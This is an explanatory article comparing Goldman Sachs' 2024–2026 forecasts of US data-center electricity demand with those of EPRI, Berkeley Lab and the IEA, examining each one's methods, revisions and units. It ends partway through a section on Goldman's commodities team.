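# Carly Davenport's Goldman Sachs forecast of US data-center electricity demand, compared with EPRI, Berkeley Lab and IEA estimates

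## What Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 and how it has revised the figure

Data centers use electricity day and night to power and cool servers, the computers that store data and run software. Total US electricity use barely grew in the decade before 2024. In April 2024, analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers would help it grow again, and that they would use about 8% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from about 3%.

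The lead author was Carly Davenport, who follows American utility companies for the bank's equity research division, which advises investors on shares. A mid-2024 issue of Goldman's *Top of Mind* series lists her under US utilities (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). By January 2026, the news service 智通財經 (2026) was describing her as head of US power and utilities equity research.

Three other organizations publish estimates that can be compared with hers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded by utilities, builds scenarios from state-level data on existing and planned sites. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) estimates that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which is part of the US Department of Energy, counts installed servers and multiplies by the power each one draws. The International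 Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, models data-center demand worldwide. In the IEA projection that Columbia Business School (2026) reproduces, US data-center electricity use rises 130% between 2024 and 2030.

The forecasts use terawatt-hours (TWh), which measure energy used over a period, and gigawatts (GW), which measure the rate of use at a given moment. One TWh is one billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Goldman's 2024 figure for 2030, 398 TWh, is therefore an average load of about 45 GW (calculated as 398 divided by 8.76). Capacity, the most power a data center is built or connected to draw, is higher than average load because no site draws its maximum all year. A headline figure in gigawatts can refer to either average load or capacity.

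### The April 2024 report

Sixteen analysts signed *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (Davenport, Singer and colleagues, 2024), dated April 28, 2024. The report sets out a base case, a low ("bear") case and a high ("bull") case.

| Case | US data-center use in 2030 | Average load (calculated) | Share of US demand | Growth per year from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 276 TWh | 32 GW | 5% | 9% |
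| Base | 398 TWh | 45 GW | 8% | 15% |
| Bull | 533 TWh | 61 GW | 11% | 20% |

In the base case, total US electricity demand grows 2.4% a year from 2022 and reaches 5,036 TWh in 2030. Data centers account for about 0.9 percentage points of that annual growth. The team's previous forecast was 1.7% a year and 4,733 TWh. The forecast changed because the analysts added explicit assumptions for data centers and AI. They still projected demand from homes, factories and other businesses from historical relationships with the economy, and used colleagues' projections for electric vehicles.

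Goldman Sachs gives the growth rate as 15% in some places and 16% in another. It also puts the added US demand at 28.7 GW, which is 251 TWh if drawn all year. Subtracting that from the forecast total leaves about 147 TWh for 2023 and gives a growth rate of 15.3% (all calculated), which is closer to 15% than to 16%.

Davenport and colleagues also expect utilities to build 47 GW of new power plants for data centers by 2030, about 60% gas and 40% wind and solar, at a cost of around $50 billion. They think existing plants can serve about half of the 28.7 GW of added demand, but the new capacity still exceeds that demand because many of the new plants would run only part of the time. For instance, they assume that solar farms average 27% of their maximum output over a year and that gas "peakers", plants that start up when demand is high, average only 15%. At the assumed rates, the 47 GW would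 deliver about 14 GW on average (calculated), or roughly half of 28.7 GW. The two figures match only if 28.7 GW is an average load, which helps in interpreting Goldman's later figures, given only in gigawatts.

### How the model works

The data-center numbers come from a worldwide model by Goldman's SUSTAIN team, whose lead analyst on data centers is Brian Singer. Davenport's utilities team used the US portion to estimate the effects on power demand, new plants and spending. A global companion report, *AI/data centers' global power surge and the Sustainability impact* (Singer, 2024), followed two days later. It has the same headline number, a 160% increase in world data-center electricity use between 2023 and 2030, excluding cryptocurrency. The base case adds about 650 TWh, the bear case 330 TWh and the bull case 1,000 TWh.

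For AI the analysts made two estimates and gave more weight to the first, which runs as follows:

- Take the bank's technology analysts' forecast of AI server shipments, which grow 76% a year over 2024–26.
- Divide the servers into high-power and low-power machines, and retire each one after five years.
- Multiply the servers in operation by the power each draws, on the assumption that efficiency improves by 5% to 8% a year.

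The other estimate starts from global demand for AI computing, which Goldman's analysts of Chinese media, internet and telecoms companies had already forecast. The team multiplied that forecast by the electricity each unit of computing needs, which they assumed would fall by 8% to 15% a year. Combining the two, they estimated that AI would add about 200 TWh of electricity use by 2030, with a range of 110 to 330 TWh.

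The number of servers matters so much because each new generation draws more power but does far more work. Davenport and colleagues compare three systems from the chip designer Nvidia, including the DGX A100, which draws up to 6.5 kilowatts (kW) and performs 5 quadrillion operations a second. The DGX B200, two generations later, draws up to 14.3 kW and performs 72 quadrillion. Power per machine has roughly doubled, while power per operation has fallen by about 85% (calculated). Whether electricity use rises or falls depends on how many of the new machines customers buy.

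The report treats this as the critical uncertainty and gives an example. A customer is planning to buy ten servers when a new model comes out that is ten times as fast and costs five times as much.

If nothing constrains the customer, it still buys ten, spends five times as much and gets ten times the computing. If its need for computing is the limit, it buys one. If its budget is the limit, it buys two and gets twice the computing. The speeds and prices in this example are hypothetical, but the Nvidia figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on electricity. Ten A100 systems draw up to 65 kW; ten B200s would draw 143 kW, two would draw 29 kW and one would draw 14 kW (calculated). The power drawn by the new systems therefore varies tenfold depending on what limits the customer's purchases.

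Goldman's base case implies that technology companies' budgets limit demand. This is a middle position, and it means the electricity forecast depends heavily on a forecast of those companies' spending.

About 450 of the 650 TWh of growth that the model projects worldwide comes from ordinary computing such as storage, streaming and business software, and AI makes up only about 20% of data-center use in 2030. The 2024 forecast therefore depended less on AI than its reputation suggests, even though "AI" is the first word of its title.

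The simpler non-AI estimate multiplies the workload by the electricity used per unit of work. The workload had grown 20% to 25% a year since 2017, and the analysts assume growth will slow to between 12% and 18% a year for 2026–30. They also assume that AI will add to this work and replace hardly any of it. Efficiency is harder to judge. Between 2015 and 2019 the world's data-center workload nearly tripled while electricity use stayed about flat, because efficiency improved by around 15% a year and companies moved their computing from small server rooms into large, well-run cloud facilities. By 2020 those facilities handled more than 90% of the work, so that move was largely over, and Goldman's analysts infer that yearly efficiency gains fell to 1% or 2% in 2020–22. For 2024–30 they assume yearly gains of 3% in the base case, 7% in the bear case and zero in the bull case.

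In a rough calculation, the efficiency assumption alone can produce nearly the whole spread between Goldman's cases. If non-AI use was about 400 TWh in 2023 and the workload grows 15% a year, use rises by about 460 TWh by 2030 with efficiency gains of 3% a year, about 240 TWh with gains of 7%, and about 665 TWh with no gains. Goldman's corresponding figures are 450, 225 and 650 TWh. Whether gains will stay as low as 3% is disputed.

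### The bank's interest in the answer

The report is investment research. Davenport and her co-authors argue that investors have underrated the companies that will supply the power, and they highlight 16 stocks across several sectors that Goldman rates as Buy. Goldman warns on the first page that it does business with companies it covers and that "the firm may have a conflict of interest". It discloses at the back that analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking, and that it was then advising Dominion Energy on a strategic matter. Dominion is the utility for Northern Virginia, the largest data-center market in the country, and the analysts present its handling of the boom as a case study, though they did not rate its stock.

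Notices like these are routine in bank research and are weak evidence against any particular number. The analysts also certify that their pay is not linked to the specific views they express. Still, the interest favors a higher demand forecast, which strengthens the case for the 16 stocks.

The text itself is fairly restrained. Davenport and colleagues think the industry could absorb $50 billion of spending on new plants, and they describe the extra demand for natural gas as notable but not revolutionary. However, they expected data-center demand to grow faster in the country as a whole than in Dominion's territory, its biggest market. Dominion forecast that load there would reach about 2.1 times the 2023 level by 2030, while Goldman's base case for the whole US is about 2.7 times (calculated). Faster growth from a smaller base elsewhere could explain this difference, but it means Dominion's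 experience cannot be used to confirm the national figure.

### The revisions, 2024 to 2026

Every later revision by Goldman's equity analysts has been upward. Most of them concern world demand and come from Singer's side of the work.

| Date | Growth in world data-center use to 2030 | Counted from | Other figures | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 160% | 2023 | US use of 398 TWh in 2030 | Davenport (US report), Singer (global report) |
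| December 2024 | 165% | 2023 | | Singer among the authors |
| Autumn 2025 | 175% | 2023 | | Singer's framework |
| February 2026 | 220% | 2023 | 905 TWh of added use, about 60% of it in the US | Singer |
| September 2026 | 170%, up from 117% | 2025 | US demand of 108 GW in 2030, up from 83 GW | Singer and Davenport |

The first two revisions were small. Lee, Mackay and colleagues (2024) raised the forecast by five percentage points in *AI/data centers' global power surge*, a report mainly about low-carbon supply. Goldman Sachs' *Data center power demand* added another ten points in autumn 2025 and compared the forecast growth in demand to adding another top-ten electricity-consuming country. It also introduced six factors, all beginning with P, that would drive or restrain growth, including server productivity, electricity prices and the availability of parts and people.

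In February 2026 Singer made a much larger revision, raising the world figure from 175% to 220% and the US share of the growth from about half to about 60%, according to Longport, a brokerage's news site. Goldman Sachs' *AI/Data Center Power Demand* (2026), the bank's own page for the report, confirms the 220% and names rising reinvestment by "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, as its theme.

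Davenport and Singer were the guests on a podcast that Goldman Sachs released on September 1, 2026. The bank's *The Outlook for Data Center Power Demand as AI Token Use Grows* (2026) gives the 170% figure in its summary of the episode. The US figures come from press accounts. 赵, in *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports the rise from 83 to 108 GW and says Goldman now expects total US electricity demand to grow 3.5% a year, up from 3.2%. 金融界's *算力狂飙下的能源悖论？* (2026) gives the same data-center figures and attributes them to the podcast.

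Singer, as 赵 reports, returns to the budget question of 2024. He says chips and AI models have become more efficient, but cheaper computing has made more uses worth paying for, and total spending has not shrunk. Goldman raised its forecast of hyperscalers' capital spending at the same time, from $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion for 2027 and from $1.5 trillion to $2.1 trillion for 2029. Budgets may still be the limit, but the analysts now expect much larger ones. If the spending forecast is wrong, the electricity forecast will very probably be wrong too.

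Their view of the obstacles has also changed. In 2024 Davenport and colleagues reported that utilities had no material concerns about the supply of generating or transmission equipment over the next five years, though they noted long waits for grid connections. In the September 2026 podcast the analysts described connection delays of up to seven years, and 赵 reports more than 300 local moratoriums on data centers. The bank's dealmakers have since raised the same concern and cited the 170% forecast. Mills (2026) describes an October 2026 Goldman report that repeats the forecast and places more than 60% of the growth in the US. The phrase in her title, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, comes from Jason Tofsky, who runs the bank's digital infrastructure investment banking.

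### The change of base year

Goldman raised its forecast even though its growth figure was 220% in February and 170% in September. The February figure counts growth from 2023 and the September figure from 2025, by which time data centers were already using much more electricity. The 170% is comparable with the 117% it replaced. If the estimate of 2025 use stayed the same, that change raises the 2030 total by about a quarter (calculated).

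The new forecast can be converted to the old 2023 base with one assumption. An increase of 905 TWh, or 220%, implies that data centers worldwide used about 411 TWh in 2023 and would use 1,316 TWh in 2030. If the 117% was this same forecast counted from 2025, then use in 2025 was about 606 TWh, the new total for 2030 is about 1,640 TWh, and growth since 2023 is close to 300% (all calculated). Goldman may have adjusted its figures between February and September, which would change the result somewhat. The podcast summary instead measures the rise in AI's power demand, which it equates to "another Japan", from the start of 2024.

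### What the 108 gigawatts measure

The podcast summary has no figure in gigawatts, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether 83 and 108 GW are average load or capacity. The two measures differ greatly, so the figures are worth checking against Goldman's other numbers.

The February forecast is the best evidence that the 83 GW figure is average demand, not capacity. It implies 543 TWh of added US use (60% of 905 TWh). Added to the 147 TWh used in 2023, that makes about 690 TWh in 2030. Drawing 83 GW all year would use 727 TWh, only about 5% more. If 83 GW were capacity, and average use were 70% of it, consumption would be just 509 TWh (all calculated). Longport also gives a separate US capacity figure of 95 GW for 2030, which would be odd if the 83 GW were capacity too.

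The forecast for behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity generated at the data center's own site, supports the same conclusion. 赵 reports that Goldman expects about 30 GW of on-site gas-fired capacity in 2030, which would actually produce a little over 20 GW and meet about 20% of data-center demand. Twenty GW is 19% of 108 GW, while the full 30 GW would be 28% (calculated). The 20% figure fits if the analysts were comparing actual output with actual use.

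Goldman's figure is therefore more likely to mean average load, as it does in the April 2024 report, though it could conceivably mean a peak slightly above the average. Some of the bank's other gigawatt figures measure something different. Its commodities team, for example, works from capacity, and Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports that 52 GW of capacity could be added in 2028.

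If 108 GW is the average load, data centers would use about 946 TWh a year (calculated). That is 2.4 times the 398 TWh in Davenport's 2024 base case and well above the 533 TWh in her bull case. It would raise data centers' share of total US demand in 2030 from 8% to about 17%, if her 2024 projection for all other demand stayed the same (calculated).

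## Forecasts built from counts of servers and chips: Berkeley Lab and the IEA

Berkeley Lab and the IEA both build their forecasts from counts of equipment, as Goldman did in 2024 for AI, but they count all the equipment, including ordinary servers, storage drives and network switches. The IEA took its method from Berkeley Lab, and the two nearly agree on how much electricity US data centers used in 2024. For 2030, however, Berkeley Lab's latest figure is 649 TWh and the IEA's is 426 TWh.

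### How the equipment count works

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, set out Berkeley Lab's calculation, which has four steps:

1. Take the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship each year, and the forecast for the next few years. Berkeley Lab gets both from market-research firms, mainly IDC and Omdia.
2. Add each year's shipments to the installed stock and remove the machines that have reached the end of their life, which is 5 years for AI servers and 5.7 years for most others.
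3. Work out each server's average power from what it draws when busy, what it draws when idle and the share of time it is busy. Multiply by the number of servers and by 8,760 hours.
4. Add storage and network equipment, then multiply by the "power usage effectiveness" (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. The national average for 2024 is 1.45, so cooling and power losses add 45% to what the equipment itself uses.

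The third step has the weakest data. Suppose an AI server has a maximum rated power of 10 kW and draws 7 kW when busy (an illustrative figure). Smith and colleagues assume an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, which here is 2 kW. They also assume that in 2030 the servers used for inference (answering users' queries) will be busy only 20% of the time, because operators have to install enough for peak hours. Such a server would average 3 kW and use more than half of its electricity while idle. If it instead idled at 3 kW and was busy 30% of the time, it would average 4.2 kW, or 40% more (all calculated).

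Nobody has good measurements showing whether 20% or 50% is the more accurate figure for idle server power. The 20% figure comes from tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed it. Other industry experts told the Berkeley Lab team that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers in a more active state so they respond quickly.

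### Berkeley Lab's 2024 range, compared with Goldman's forecast

In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress asked for the first of Berkeley Lab's two recent reports. That report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), estimates that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity that year. Most of the acceleration came from servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing for AI.

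Berkeley Lab's 2024 report gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity. The high end assumes the highest value for every uncertain quantity: GPU shipments, how hard the AI servers work, and how much energy cooling needs. The low end assumes the lowest value for each. These quantities are unlikely to all be high or all be low together, so the two ends are better read as outer limits. The report gives no central estimate, so the middle of the range is not its forecast.

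Goldman forecasts 398 TWh for 2030. At 15% growth a year, that implies about 301 TWh in 2028, which is below Berkeley Lab's low end. Even Goldman's bull case implies only about 370 TWh in 2028 (both 2028 figures are calculated). The government laboratory's December 2024 range therefore suggested that the bank's headline forecast was too low.

Goldman's forecast is lower partly because it starts from about 147 TWh in 2023, against Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh. If use grew from 176 TWh at Goldman's 15% a year, it would reach 354 TWh in 2028, just inside Berkeley Lab's range. The lower start therefore more than explains why Goldman falls below the low end. However, it explains only about a third of the gap between Goldman's forecast and the middle of the range (roughly 450 TWh), and slower growth explains the rest (all calculated).

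### The IEA's projection and its 2026 update

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, puts world data-center electricity use at 415 TWh in 2024 and 945 TWh in 2030. US use grows by about 240 TWh, to 425 TWh in 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*.

Goldman's April 2024 forecast that worldwide use would grow by 650 TWh, or 160%, implies a total of about 1,056 TWh in 2030, 12% above the IEA's 945 TWh. The growth rates are almost the same, since the IEA's data show a 163% rise from 360 TWh in 2023, but Goldman started from a higher figure, about 406 TWh. The two US forecasts are close in both 2023 and 2030. The IEA's rises from 154 TWh to 425 TWh, and Goldman's from about 147 TWh to 398 TWh. Goldman's totals, except the 398 TWh, and the growth rate in the IEA's data are calculated.

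This is the best support from outside the bank for Davenport's original number, but it is not fully independent, because both forecasts rely on the technology industry's expectations of server shipments.

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) updated the IEA's projections in April 2026 and barely changed the central one. In that projection, US data centers use 183 TWh in 2024, 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030. The alternative cases, which the IEA publishes only for the world, changed more.

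| IEA case | Main assumption | World use in 2035, 2025 report | World use in 2030, 2026 update | World use in 2035, 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends and known bottlenecks | about 1,200 TWh (calculated) | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, bottlenecks ease | over 1,700 TWh | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand, better hardware and software | about 970 TWh | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
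| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local delays | about 700 TWh | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA's range for 2030 has narrowed. Spencer and Singh recall that data-center electricity use tripled by 2030 in the 2025 report's Lift-Off Case, which would be roughly 1,250 TWh (calculated). The figure in the update is 1,008 TWh. They think shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made very fast growth less likely before 2030, though they see more room for it afterwards. They describe the low-growth Headwinds Case as largely unchanged, but its 2035 figure is about a third higher than before.

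Spencer and Singh acknowledge that booming investment and longer lists of planned projects seem to call for a higher Base Case. They kept it unchanged because they expect financial and physical obstacles to offset both. That expectation is a judgment, and Goldman's analysts raised their forecast in 2026 after considering many of the same obstacles. The IEA has held its position, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), which appeared on November 19, more than two months after Goldman's latest increase.

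The IEA also reports that world data-center electricity demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. This is weaker confirmation than a measured total would be, because the 2025 figure is an estimate, and the largest cloud companies had not yet published their electricity use for that year when Spencer and Singh were writing.

### Berkeley Lab's higher forecast of June 2026

Two months after the IEA's update, Berkeley Lab published a much higher forecast for the US. Its new central forecast, the Reference Case, is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues slightly lowered their estimates of past use, mainly because IDC had reduced its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, at the low end of the earlier report's projections.

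The 2028 figure is near the middle of the old range and about 50% higher than Goldman's 2024 forecast for the same year (calculated). The gap is wider for 2030, at 649 TWh against Goldman's 398 TWh.

Smith and colleagues also changed how they present uncertainty. They vary one assumption at a time, which shows how much each one matters, and then combine the extremes, as they did in 2024.

| Berkeley Lab case | Change from the Reference Case | US use in 2030 | Difference |
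|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | | 649 TWh | |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips shipped | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years, not 5 | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | AI servers draw 30% of rated power when idle, not 20%; inference servers are busy 30% of the time, not 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
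| All low assumptions | Combined | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All high assumptions | Combined | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

ASICs, or application-specific integrated circuits, are chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use. A shorter lifetime lowers electricity use because the model holds server purchases constant, so when each server fails sooner, fewer are running at any time. High Inference Energy has the largest single effect, adding 133 TWh (calculated) with the same number of servers.

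The combined range runs from 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity, with the Reference Case at 11.8%. These shares are based on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's forecast of total demand. They imply a total of about 5,500 TWh in 2030 (calculated), whereas Goldman's 2024 forecast assumed 5,036 TWh. Because the totals differ, it is safer to compare the forecasts in terawatt-hours than in percentages.

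### Why energy use can rise when forecasts of chip shipments fall

Forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half between Berkeley Lab's two reports, but the electricity forecast did not fall, because the chips are getting larger and more powerful. IDC's forecasts of revenue from AI chips rose substantially during 2025 even as the forecast number of units fell.

The unit of counting also changed. A modern AI chip can contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The supply of dies limits production, so IDC's analysts forecast the amount of silicon and express it as an equivalent number of Nvidia B300 chips, a recent high-end model. If a manufacturer puts twice as much silicon into each chip, it ships half as many chips, but total power stays about the same because power rises with the area of silicon. A fall in the number of chips is therefore,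 by itself, weak evidence of lower electricity use.

Annual shipments still grow in the new forecast, from about 7 million AI chips in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Over the same period, the stock of AI servers grows from roughly 4 million to nearly 19 million, and the average power of a server with custom chips rises from 950 watts to over 2 kW. The new forecast assumes that inference servers are busy less than the 40% of the time Berkeley Lab assumed in 2024, but these increases outweigh the effect of that change.

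There is reason for caution about the range, though, because Smith and colleagues test a 15% change in shipments, while their main data supplier halved its own chip forecast within about two years. Some of that revision was only a change of units, but the researchers say that frequent changes and uncertainties remain.

### Why the IEA and Berkeley Lab disagree about 2030

The IEA and Berkeley Lab differ almost entirely in how fast they expect US data-center electricity use to grow after 2025. Their 2025 figures are close, at 224 TWh for the IEA and about 234 TWh for Berkeley Lab. From 2025 to 2030, the IEA's figure grows about 14% a year and Berkeley Lab's about 23%. All of these numbers except the 224 TWh are calculated.

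Different assumptions about cooling and other overhead account for roughly a quarter of the gap. The IEA assumes a US average PUE of 1.23 in 2030, while Berkeley Lab assumes 1.36. The computing equipment alone uses 345 TWh in the IEA's projection and about 477 TWh in Berkeley Lab's (the quarter and the 477 TWh are calculated).

The rest must come from the number of machines, their power or how heavily they are used. Smith and colleagues compared their result with the IEA's 2025 projection and attributed the difference to shipment forecasts. The documentation partly supports this. Spencer and Singh list as their central input a 2024 IDC dataset with forecasts to 2028, and check it against newer data from Omdia and others. Berkeley Lab used IDC data from late 2025, and its forecast of server shipments for 2028 is 20% higher than in its 2024 report.

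Power per server may also matter. The IEA takes the technical characteristics of servers from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which covered Nvidia's GPUs only up to the H100. The 2026 report adds several later models that draw more power. If the IEA did not make a similar adjustment, it assumes too little power per server. On the other hand, the 2024 report assumed busier inference servers than the 2026 report does, which would push the IEA's figure up.

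IDC does not know how many custom chips go to data centers abroad, so Berkeley Lab's Reference Case assigns all of them to the US. That is surely too many, since Google sells computing time on its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan, among other places. If 15% more custom chips add 15 TWh, all of them together account for about 100 TWh. If a third of them were abroad, the US total would fall by about 33 TWh, a small part of the 223 TWh gap (calculated).

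Finally, the two organizations try to forecast different things. Spencer and Singh adjust their expectations for bottlenecks. Smith and colleagues extend current trends and leave out changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of power, because estimating their effect "would require speculation that goes beyond available data". Berkeley Lab's figure is therefore closer to what the ordered and forecast equipment would use if operators could plug all of it in. It is probably the better guide to the industry's plans, but the IEA's is probably closer to actual demand if the bottlenecks persist.

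### From energy to capacity

Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh equals an average load of 74 GW (calculated). Smith and colleagues convert this to 148 GW of grid connections by assuming a utilization rate of 50%. At that rate, data centers on average draw half the power they have requested from the grid, because they need backup equipment and room for maintenance. Shehabi and colleagues used the same rate in 2024 to convert their 2028 range of electricity use to 74 to 132 GW. Smith and colleagues say the true rate is not well documented and that operators are trying to raise it.

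The IEA's 49% rate for the US in 2030 is similar but measures something different. Its capacity figure, 100 GW, is the rated power of installed equipment, including cooling. Sites usually have less equipment than their design allows, so those data centers' grid connections would probably total more than 100 GW.

Goldman's September 2026 figure of 108 GW could be an average load or a capacity. If it is an average load, which is more likely, it equals 946 TWh a year, above the top of Berkeley Lab's range. If it is capacity, at 50% utilization it would be about 473 TWh a year, below the bottom of that range (calculated).

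### What a count of machines misses

Counting shipped servers has one clear advantage over using lists of planned data centers, because each server ships only once. A developer may ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, so a forecast based on those requests can count the same project more than once.

However, orders for AI chips extend only six months to two years ahead, and shipment figures beyond that are themselves forecasts. Custom chips are especially hard to count because their manufacturers report only total revenue from them, not volumes for each customer, and the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they have installed. Omdia expects far more of these chips than IDC does, although it may be including some that are unrelated to AI.

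Berkeley Lab's calculation also leaves out the grid. It adds a server to the working stock in the year the server ships, and counts it as running even if its building has to wait three years for a grid connection.

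## Forecasts built from growth scenarios and lists of projects: EPRI and Goldman's commodities team

EPRI and Goldman's commodities analysts forecast electricity use from lists of data centers that are running, under construction or planned. These lists are useful for forecasting because developers usually announce a site well before they install the equipment. EPRI adopted this method gradually. In its first forecast, a month after Davenport's report, it applied growth rates to an estimate of current use.

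### EPRI's growth rates of 2024

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) estimates that US data centers used about 152 TWh in 2023 and applies four constant growth rates to that figure.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Source of the rate | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | Statista projection of the industry's financial growth, from before ChatGPT | 196 TWh | 4.6% |
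| Moderate | 5% | Expert assessment for EPRI | 214 TWh | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | McKinsey estimate and another expert assessment for EPRI | 296 TWh | 6.8% |
| Higher | 15% | Expert assessment for EPRI, with rapid AI growth and limited efficiency gains | 404 TWh | 9.1% |

EPRI's highest scenario, 404 TWh, nearly equals Goldman's base case of 398 TWh. Both assume growth of about 15% a year for seven years, and Goldman's starting figure, about 147 TWh, was only 3% below EPRI's (calculated). EPRI's share of US electricity is higher, at 9.1% compared with Goldman's 8%, because EPRI assumed that all other electricity use would grow by just 1% a year. As a share of Goldman's forecast of total demand, EPRI's 404 TWh is also 8% (calculated).

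The two forecasts seem to be independent. EPRI surveyed its sources in November 2023, five months before Goldman's report came out. EPRI's reference list includes interviews that the research firm PreScouter conducted with data-center specialists, which were probably the basis of the expert assessments. Goldman's 15% came from its own models of servers and workloads.

Even so, the match is weak support for Goldman's number. EPRI presents the 15% rate as an expert's judgment and doesn't calculate it from servers or sites. It was also the highest of EPRI's four rates, so Goldman's central forecast was close to EPRI's upper limit. EPRI's next scenario down was 26% below Goldman's figure (calculated). The IEA's estimate for 2025, 224 TWh, is already higher than EPRI's two lowest scenarios for 2030.

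EPRI's May 2024 figures exclude cryptocurrency mining, as do Goldman's and Berkeley Lab's, so all three cover the same kinds of data center. EPRI's later reports include mining, which probably makes a modest difference. EPRI cites estimates that mining used about 110 TWh worldwide in 2022 and that the US share of Bitcoin mining rose to 38% in 2021, which together suggest about 42 TWh a year in the US (calculated).

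EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (October 2024) was the first report to include mining. In its three scenarios, data centers' electricity use grows by 6%, 12% or 18% a year and reaches 5% to 11% of the US total in 2030. The growth rates were still assumptions, this time about how quickly recent growth would slow. But EPRI now estimated current use partly from lists of individual sites, including the tracking service Baxtel's database of more than 2,500 US data centers.

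### EPRI's project count of 2026

In February 2026 EPRI began to use such lists for the future as well. It sorted projects by stage and assumed that developers would complete a certain share of each group by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the shares:

| Case | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
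| Low | Most | 25% | None | 380 TWh | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | about 575 TWh (calculated) | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 790 TWh | 17% |

The medium figure follows from the other two cases, which both imply that everything except data centers will use about 3,850 TWh. All three cases include electricity that data centers generate on site, so the grid would not have to supply the full amounts.

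EPRI says the new projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because of a surge in projects over the previous 18 months. It seems to mean the October 2024 scenarios. If data centers used about 155 TWh in 2023, roughly the 4% share that EPRI gives, growth of 6% and 18% a year would bring that to about 233 and 494 TWh in 2030, and the new range is about 60% above both. The new range is almost double the May 2024 range of 196 to 404 TWh (all calculated). *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott 2026), a presentation by an EPRI vice president, also compares the new cases with three scenarios from 2024, not four.

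Goldman's 2024 forecast was near the top of EPRI's earlier range but is near the bottom of its current one. EPRI's low case reaches 380 TWh even though it assumes that developers complete only a quarter of the projects in advanced planning. Removing mining would lower each case by perhaps 42 TWh, or 11% of the low case and 5% of the high one (calculated). If the equity team's September 2026 figure of 108 GW is an average load, it is above EPRI's high case.

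In *Powering Intelligence*, a short summary of the 2026 report, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues describe their range as roughly consistent through 2028 with Berkeley Lab's December 2024 projections. This agreement was useful support because Berkeley Lab counts chips, while EPRI counts buildings. EPRI's low case is now well below the 521 TWh at the bottom of the 2026 range from Smith and colleagues, but its medium and high cases fall within that range.

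Blanford and colleagues also give the capacity behind the scenarios, 56 to 132 GW in 2030. This "nominal" capacity is the rated power of the computing equipment alone, while the scenarios' electricity use in terawatt-hours includes cooling. The average load is 77% of nominal capacity in the low case and 68% in the high case. If cooling and other overhead add 36% to capacity, as Berkeley Lab assumes for 2030, these utilization rates fall to 57% and 50% (all four rates are calculated here), close to Berkeley Lab's 50% for grid connections.

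EPRI's high figure of 132 GW is easy to confuse with the identical figure in Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, and *Data Center Flexibility* (2026), a presentation by the consultancy Teneo, lists the two together. EPRI's figure is for computing equipment in 2030, while Berkeley Lab's is for power demand in 2028. Scott gives 94 GW for EPRI's high case, close to that case's average load of 90 GW (calculated).

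### The commodities team's forecast to 2027

EPRI assumed in its scenarios what share of planned projects would be completed, while Goldman's commodities team, which forecasts power and gas markets, compared past schedules with what actually opened. In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026), Goldman analysts Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart forecast that data-center power demand would more than double in two years.

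| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added | 8.5 GW | 13.6 GW | 36.3 GW |
| Capacity at year-end | about 45 GW (calculated) | about 59 GW (calculated) | about 95 GW |
| Demand | 31 GW | 41 GW | 66 GW |

They start with records of individual sites from the data firm Aterio, which draws on permits, official announcements and satellite images of construction. They then reduce the scheduled capacity to allow for delays and cancellations. In the past, about 72% of data centers due to open within four quarters opened on time. The analysts assume about 60% for the coming year and 50% for the next two years, because plans are less reliable further ahead. Finally, they multiply the resulting capacity by a utilization rate of 70%.

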